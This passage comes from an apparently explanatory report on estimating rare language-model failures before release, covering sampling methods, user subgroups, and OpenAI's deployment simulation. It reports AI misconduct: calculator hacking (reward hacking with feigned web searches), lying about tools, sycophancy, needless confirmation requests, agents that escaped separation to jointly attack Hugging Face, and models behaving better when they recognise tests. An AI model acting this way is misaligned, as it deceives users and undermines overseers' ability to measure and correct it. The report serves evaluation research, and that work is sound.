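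The method's estimates were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), an underestimate can hide a real failure, whereas an overestimate causes a false alarm or wastes auditing effort.

When the method used 1,000 queries to forecast the aggregate risk across as many as 500,000, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. The method also worked for behaviour that no user was trying to cause. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave the same model these prompts, along with multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek more power. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average,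 compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

A model can word harmful advice in many ways, so a single fixed sentence represents it poorly. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 responses to each query and counted those containing a key term. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but the elicitation probabilities were probably much higher in this experiment, which leaves less room for large errors on this scale.

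All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the queries after release come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from records of past use or a small beta test, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it. Their experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require extrapolating by a factor of a million.

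Even if both sets are drawn from the same distribution, the test can be too small to include every important kind of query. Suppose one query in 500 uses a trick that works 30% of the time, while all the others almost never work. A test of 100 queries has an 82% chance of containing no example of the trick. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them doesn't account for the trick, which would come up about 20 times in 10,000 conversations.

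Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast could be much too low on real prompts. They used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. Tests on 44 prompts led to underestimates for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These results show that the method's tendency to overestimate can't be relied on as a safety margin. They don't represent its usual error, because they are worst cases from tests less than half the size of the smallest that Jones and colleagues used.

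Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow a straight line. In an artificial game where a model had to protect a password, this training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. Their first attempt on the toxic prompts produced models that answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept normal replies almost intact and reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. They warn that a model trained this way might lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

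### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

The forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, and ordinary sampling is a slow way to get them. If a harmful response has a probability of 0.0001, a developer who samples 500 responses has only about a 5% chance of seeing it once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples by drawing them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correcting for the difference. This is a form of importance sampling, and the estimate is

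(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), summed over k sampled responses,

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, P is the original model's probability of writing the response, and Q is the unsafe version's.

If the unsafe version writes the harmful response with probability 0.2, 500 samples will contain it about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a case. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's probability.

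To make the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to the model's activity while it writes. If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few heavily weighted responses can dominate the estimate. To prevent this, the researchers let the original model influence each word, or take over after the opening words, and search for the combination that gives the steadiest estimates. The method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to reach matching estimates, and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

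The same study shows how much a single test can miss. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models, without using tricks to get round their safety training. For each request, they compared one response, made by always choosing the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled responses.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response in one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 attempts |
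|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the responses, and its mistakes also add up over 10,000 attempts. If it wrongly flagged an average of one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even if the tested model never misbehaved. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than this, at least for that model's responses, but they could still account for part of the increase.

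Small changes in wording also had large effects. Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful response to one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the most effective of 25 paraphrases. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how often the model will respond harmfully when many people ask for the same thing in their own words.

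Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. They tested it only on single requests to models that do not reason at length before answering.

Liu and colleagues do not need an unsafe version. Their program starts many responses at once and pauses at intervals, using the model's internal activity to judge which ones seem to be heading towards the behaviour. It makes more copies of those and drops some of the others, adjusting their weights to keep the total probability correct. Suppose 2 of 100 half-written responses seem to be heading towards the behaviour, so together they represent 2% of the probability. The program might continue them as 50 copies, each representing 0.04%. If five copies end in the harmful behaviour, the estimate is 5 × 0.04% = 0.2%. A poor choice of which responses to copy makes the estimate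 noisier, but it remains correct on average.

Other methods search across prompts. Kim and colleagues calculate that ordinary sampling would need ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Their method learns which numbers in a mathematics problem tend to cause errors, samples those more often and corrects the estimate for the extra sampling. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs, with the largest reduction where failures were most concentrated. It also distinguished between models that an ordinary benchmark would rate as equally good. On one problem, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other.

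*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour from a model's responses alone, so its method works on closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method breaks a rare event into more common steps. If 10% of prompts produce a response of over 1,000 words, and 10% of those responses exceed 3,000 words, then 1% of all prompts produce a response of over 3,000 words. With as few as 200 runs, the researchers could estimate the chance of extremely long responses, which waste computing power. But their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour. Deployment simulation, which replays real conversations to an unreleased model, uses realistic prompts but becomes imprecise for very rare behaviour.

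### Behaviour that needs many copies

A larger number of users gives the model more chances to misbehave. It can also cause problems that arise only when many copies of a model act at the same time, which testing one copy at a time would never reveal. If one AI agent retries a failed request to a website every second, it adds negligible traffic. If 50,000 copies do so at once, they could take the website down, even though each copy is behaving exactly as it did in the tests.

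Copies that can communicate may also do things together that none would do alone, and the opportunities for this grow faster than the number of copies. Ten copies can form 45 pairs, while 1,000 can form 499,500. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and together reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

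A rare action by one agent can change the environment for all the others. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a shared message board, and half of all agents would use one if they came across it. A test with 100 agents has about a 1% chance of producing a message board. A run with 30,000 agents has a 95% chance, and if every agent comes across the board, about 15,000 will use it. Multiplying the one-in-10,000 rate by 30,000 would predict only three misbehaving agents.

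To test for such behaviour, a developer has to run many copies together, with the shared tools and storage they will have in use. Because the copies can influence one another, each run of the whole group counts as a single trial. If a developer ran 1,000 copies together 30 times and never saw the behaviour, the upper limit on its rate, by the rule of three, would still be about one run in ten.

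## Why more varied users produce behaviour that tests missed

Running more tests helps a developer find rare behaviour only if the tests include the inputs that cause it. Ten million test conversations in English give no direct evidence about how a chatbot answers in Welsh. After release, the model is used by people whose language, knowledge, mood and aims differ from the testers'. It may often fail some of these people even while its average results stay good.

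### The overall rate as a sum over groups

Divide users into groups, such as speakers of different languages. If sᵢ is group i's share of all queries and rᵢ is the rate of some behaviour in that group's queries, the overall rate is

r = Σ sᵢ · rᵢ, summed over all groups i.

The tests have their own shares, tᵢ. If each group's rate is the same in testing and in use, the gap between use and testing is

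Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ) · rᵢ.

Researchers call a change in these shares subpopulation shift. The storm in the airline example caused such a shift by raising the share of upset customers. If tᵢ is zero, the developer cannot measure rᵢ by running more tests of the same kind.

Suppose a group makes up 1 in 1,000 users, and a developer recruits 500 testers at random. The chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. If the model fails on 5% of this group's queries and never fails anyone else, the overall failure rate is 0.001 × 5% = 0.005%. But a product with 100 million users would have 100,000 from this group. If each sent one query a day, the model would fail 5,000 times a day.

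By the rule of three, the developer would need about 60,000 randomly chosen queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If all the queries came from the group, 59 would be enough. Recruiting from the group takes about a thousandth as many queries, but the developer has to know that the group matters.

In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), software picked out about 38,000 conversations, from a sample of 1 million, in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated judge found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the guidance conversations, which therefore accounted for 3 of the 9 percentage points (0.12 × 25%). The rate for all other topics combined was about 7%. If the share about relationships grew to 30% and nothing else changed,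 the overall rate would rise to about 12%, even though the model was the same.

### How users differ

Dialect can affect how well a model serves someone. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to complete shopping tasks, such as returning an order, with the help of an agent built on GPT-4o. The tasks came from τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with American participants.

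| Age | Speakers of Standard American English | Speakers of African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black and all the speakers of the other dialect were White, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The oldest age group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. GPT-4o is also an old model.

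A test with simulated customers would have missed the gap. They were also unusually polite, using phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of messages, compared with 20% for real people. When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, they attributed 62% of the failures with real people to the user alone, compared with 40% in the simulations. Real users misread instructions or followed only some of them, which a product has to handle.

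A user's emotional state can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer, then compared them with the originals on factual and medical questions. The warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher. When the questions included a statement that the user was sad, the difference grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness had no significant effect. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would probably have missed the problem.

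Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the cause. They found that fine-tuning made models less reliable even when it left their tone neutral, and they blame a mismatch between the fine-tuning data and the test questions. But Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold tone, and those models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell by as much as 13. Whichever explanation is right, emotionally neutral questions understated how unreliable the warm models were with sad users.

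People also differ in how much they say at once. An expert may state every requirement in the first message, while a novice may mention each one only when an answer shows that it is missing. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on simulated versions of both styles. Across six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread over several messages. The models tended to guess the missing details, offer a full solution too early and then stick to it. Their best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts was much wider.

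The models could evidently still do the tasks, since Liu, Zhu and colleagues reduced the loss significantly by adding a program that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions (*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2026). A longer conversation also gives the user more chances to push back. In Anthropic's guidance data, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others.

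Users connect different tools to their agents. Twenty optional tools, each on or off, allow more than a million combinations, and a developer can test only a few of them. The setup can greatly affect performance, as with the coding model that solved far more problems in one agent program than in another. An agent with tools can also act on a misunderstanding. In the shopping study, the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details in 25% of tasks with Standard American English speakers and 39% with African American Vernacular English speakers.

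Some people use a model for things its developer did not plan for. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes OpenAI's admission that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more harm when someone is deciding whether to leave a marriage than when they want help with a spreadsheet. OpenAI had not made personal advice a primary focus, which may help explain why it released the April 2025 update without a specific test for sycophancy.

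### Equal test scores, different models

Two models with the same test score can behave differently with unfamiliar users, even if the developer trained them the same way on the same data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on test data resembling the training data. The developer cannot tell these models apart by their test scores, so which one they get depends partly on chance.

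Suppose a model predicts travel time in minutes as

u × kilometres + v × traffic lights.

Every road in its training data has one traffic light per kilometre and takes three minutes per kilometre, so any u and v that add up to 3 give perfect predictions. Because the two inputs are always equal, training changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. If the weights start at u = 1 and v = 0, they end at u = 2 and v = 1. If they start at u = 0 and v = 1, they end at u = 1 and v = 2. The two models agree on every road in the training city, but for a 10-kilometre motorway with no traffic lights, the first predicts 20 minutes and the second predicts 10.

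A number called the random seed determines a model's starting weights and often the order of its training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in their seeds. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and on heavily altered versions of such photographs.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
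|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Distribution shift lowered the average accuracy, while underspecification made the copies' scores vary, with a spread 24 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 points on pixelated images. A developer could not have used scores on ordinary photographs to pick the copy that did best on pixelated ones, because the researchers found no clear relationship between the two scores.

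The same problem can affect particular groups of people. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions, and some had larger accuracy gaps between skin types than others. The evidence was only suggestive, because some skin types had few images. They also trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies' judgements matched people's about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the copies varied more in how closely the strength of their association between a profession and women matched the share of its workers who were women, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.7.

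Later work has found large differences between newer language models trained with different seeds. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. All the models finished with a similar loss. The researchers then taught them a new task, calculating angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The median model reached 89% accuracy on new questions of this kind. On questions that mixed the two regions, the models' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

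Choosing the models with the lowest initial training loss would not have helped. Of the 27 with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that did best on mixed questions, about as many as expected by chance. Yang and Park traced the difference to how each model represented the cities internally. A weak model did better on mixed questions when they trained it to copy a strong model's internal representation, but not when they trained it to copy the strong model's answers. The cities are an artificial test, but they also improved two ordinary language models by copying representations.

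The seed can matter in larger models too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Across three seeds, the share of responses that omitted the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, so some behaviours were much more stable than others. Safety behaviour can also vary between training runs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the harmful requests a small model fails to refuse depend more on its particular training run than on its training data.

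Other results are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million weights and found that training went much the same way whatever the seed, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models did not. But the predictions agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones, so a new training run may change the model most on the inputs that tests are most likely to omit.

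A developer that retrains a model should therefore repeat its tests on each group, even if the data and the overall score have not changed. D'Amour and colleagues similarly conclude that a result on unusual inputs applies to one checkpoint and does not show how well the training method works in general.

### What large samples of real use show

AI companies can measure how common some groups are by analysing the conversations they hold. Outside researchers mostly have to rely on public collections such as WildChat. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of serious distress or unusual attachment to ChatGPT. The last column applies the estimates to 800 million weekly users, a figure cited by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

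| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

A random panel of 500 users would have a 70% chance of including nobody from the first group and a 47% chance of including nobody from the second. The figures for the two groups are shares, sᵢ, and do not measure how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses in these areas by 65% to 80% in real use, but it does not give the rates before or after, so the overall rate of harmful responses remains unknown.

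OpenAI also tested the models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. An automated judge rated 92% of the updated model's responses as meeting OpenAI's standards, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. The company had chosen conversations likely to cause failures, so the earlier model would have done much better in typical conversations. Clinicians agreed on what counted as a good response only 71% to 77% of the time.

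Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. The apparent rate would be 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for a subtler kind of harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values. A small model first removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe, and software grouped similar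 cases into summaries so the researchers did not have to read users' conversations.

The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations. For example, Claude sometimes agreed with people that they were under surveillance or that they were prophets. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In 0.048% of conversations, there was evidence that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018%, the user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written, which they then regretted.

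About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so it lowered the average. A developer that tested mainly on programming tasks could conclude that the problem barely existed.

The rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's. That is a loose standard, because it counts rating a moderate case as severe as a match, and the headline figure depends on telling those two levels apart. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not detect harm that appeared later. Its results may not apply to other companies' users.

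Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that the share with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment grew over that period. Risky topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. The model may have changed for the worse, users may have begun to confide more, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a risk of disempowerment more often than to others, so a developer that trained on these ratings could make the problem worse.

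### Whether a general model works equally well for everyone

Language models learn from text by many kinds of people, so it is reasonable to expect a model that works well for most users to work well for the rest. Some results support this. In the shopping study, success rates among people aged 18 to 34 were 46% in India, 44% in Kenya and 44% in Nigeria, compared with 49% for speakers of Standard American English. The differences were not statistically significant, though with about 40 people per group the study could have missed a gap of several points.

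Improvements for one group of users may also help others. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. The new model was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in relationship conversations, and it also improved on guidance topics in general. Anthropic cautions that it changed many other things between the two models, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from this training.

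But a generally capable model can still perform worse with some users and in some situations. GPT-4o's success rate was 11 points lower with speakers of one American dialect than with speakers of another. GPT-5 was more capable, but it handled difficult mental-health conversations poorly until OpenAI worked on them specifically. In Yang and Park's experiment, most models learned to calculate angles within each region, but 216 of the 278 showed no real ability to do so across regions.

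A developer therefore needs to test the model with the groups for which a failure would be most serious, even when it does well overall. OpenAI began doing this in October 2025, when it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests. It had learned from real conversations that it needed these tests.

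## Forecasting deployed behaviour by replaying real conversations

A developer about to replace a chatbot's model usually has millions of conversations with the old one. These contain the dialects, moods and unplanned uses that invented tests tend to omit, in roughly their real proportions. Deployment simulation replays the openings of such conversations to the unreleased model and measures how often its replies go wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this and how well the forecasts matched the models' behaviour after release.

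### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each message and everything before it, and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
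4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and write instructions for a grader, a language model that labels each reply. They then leave the instructions unchanged.
5. The share of replies that the grader flags for each kind of misbehaviour becomes the forecast.
6. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

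For example, a user might ask for a train time, get a wrong answer and complain. The replayed opening contains the question, the old model's wrong answer and the complaint, and the new model writes only the reply to the complaint. This tests how the new model responds to a realistic annoyed user, although it might have given the right time and avoided the complaint.

In the notation used earlier, the forecast is r(M′, D, Eₛ), where M′ is the new model, D is the mix of old conversations and Eₛ is the replay software. The rate after release is r(M′, D′, E′), where D′ is the mix of conversations after release and E′ is the product. The forecast is therefore good only if people keep using the product in much the same way and the replay software behaves like the product.

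The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Software first removed identifying details from the conversations. The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate, and most of the rest were kinds of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results.

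The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The team therefore made the published forecasts without knowing the results, but OpenAI did not have those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

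### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing safety tests, which cover nine of the harmful-content categories and consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other used each of the previous model's rates as the forecast for the new model.

It is easiest to forecast whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across the three releases, the rate of one of the nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). The difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%), all of which the simulation also got right. Three of the five cases that only the simulation got right concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts, so the comparison gave no direction. The simulation's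 lead was smaller when the researchers also counted small changes, with 20 of 27 cases correct against 16 for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

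| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

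Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score for a forecast p, when the grader flags K of N replies, was

−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N.

This measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct, so a lower score is better. Common behaviours affect the average most. The simulation scored worse overall, but it would have scored better than the other method if fabricated facts, which it forecast poorly, had been excluded. Its good forecast for lying about tools improved its score by almost as much as the fabricated-facts forecast worsened it. Because these two categories affect the result so much, the study can't establish which method is better in general.

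A copying error also affected the result. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was. The simulation was slightly ahead of that assumption until the team corrected the figure.

OpenAI puts more weight on the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of these, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but they can't tell before release which categories will have them. Focusing on these 11 categories also favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them. The comparison with difficult prompts is fairer because neither method had an automatic disadvantage.

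### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast concerned a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and considers it a form of reward hacking. In a passage Jayjader quotes on a discussion forum, OpenAI blames a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool and says the fault made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release.

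Calculator hacking is a useful test of the audit because it was new in GPT-5.1, while the replayed conversations came from GPT-5. When the researchers replayed those conversations with GPT-5.1, the model produced the fault and the automated audit detected it, so OpenAI could have found it before release. But this is a single retrospective success with an unusually common fault, and Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new misalignment in these releases to test the audit on.

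For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated how common a fault would have to be for its absence from the findings to be evidence against it. A fault with a rate of 2.86 in 100,000 would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were at most ten such faults, the chance that any of them appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 5%. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a fault that appears ten times. The discovery of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 doesn't establish this, because that fault was far more common.

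The rate of a known fault was still hard to predict. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer that trusted the forecast would have believed the fault had nearly disappeared, when it had become three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

### Imperfect replay and changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the product or because users' conversations change. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4 after its release. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any difference in the rates of a behaviour came from the replay. They then compared this replay with one that gave GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4. Both replays used the same model and software, so the difference between their results came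 from the conversations.

The two errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / own-conversation rate) × (own-conversation rate / real rate).

Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 40, replaying the model's own conversations gives 10, and replaying older conversations gives 15. Replaying makes the estimate four times too low, but using older conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast ends up about 2.7 times too low.

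Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the worst of the 20 forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search may return different pages a month later, and calculator hacking depends on how the model uses such a tool. Changes in users' conversations had a smaller effect, probably because people used GPT-5.4 for much the same things as GPT-5.2.

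Conversations still change while a single model is in use. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so the variation may not have come only from users. The researchers had sampled conversations from several weeks, but now think that using only the most recent ones would reduce the error.

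A developer can avoid some replay errors by comparing simulations of two models. If the simulation halves every rate, 20 and 30 cases become 10 and 15, but the increase is still 50%. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used this approach to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. Its statistical test allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm for each category, with no correction for testing many categories. Across 20 unchanged categories, about two would appear to change by chance.

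The card does not compare OpenAI's earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with that model's real rates, because OpenAI had changed its simulation software too much for a fair comparison. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations to GPT-5.5, the median error was still a factor of 1.5.

### Whether models recognise a test

Forecasts would also be wrong if a model recognised the replay as a test and behaved better than it does in real use. Williams and colleagues looked for this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each exchange and judged whether it came from a test. A monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Another monitor looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how others will grade, reward or oversee the model's work.

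| Measure | Traditional alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges the exchange to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy also recognised ordinary mathematics and coding tests almost every time. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

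Replayed conversations were much more like real ones. The copy classified 5.1% of them as tests, and the rates for all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This is reassuring, but the first measure shows only that a model can identify a test when asked, and the copy that wrote the reply may never have assessed whether it was in one.

To find out whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity linked to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. The share of responses in which the model mentioned a test fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the pattern, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Recognising the tests had therefore probably made the model behave better. But suppressing a pattern linked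 to suspicious content might also make a model less cautious in general, so the loss of awareness may not account for the whole increase.

A model can recognise a test and still misbehave, or misjudge what the testers want. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes a test in which a model first completes a survey in private. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. During training, the o3 model reasoned more and more about oversight in this test, but it took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the start.

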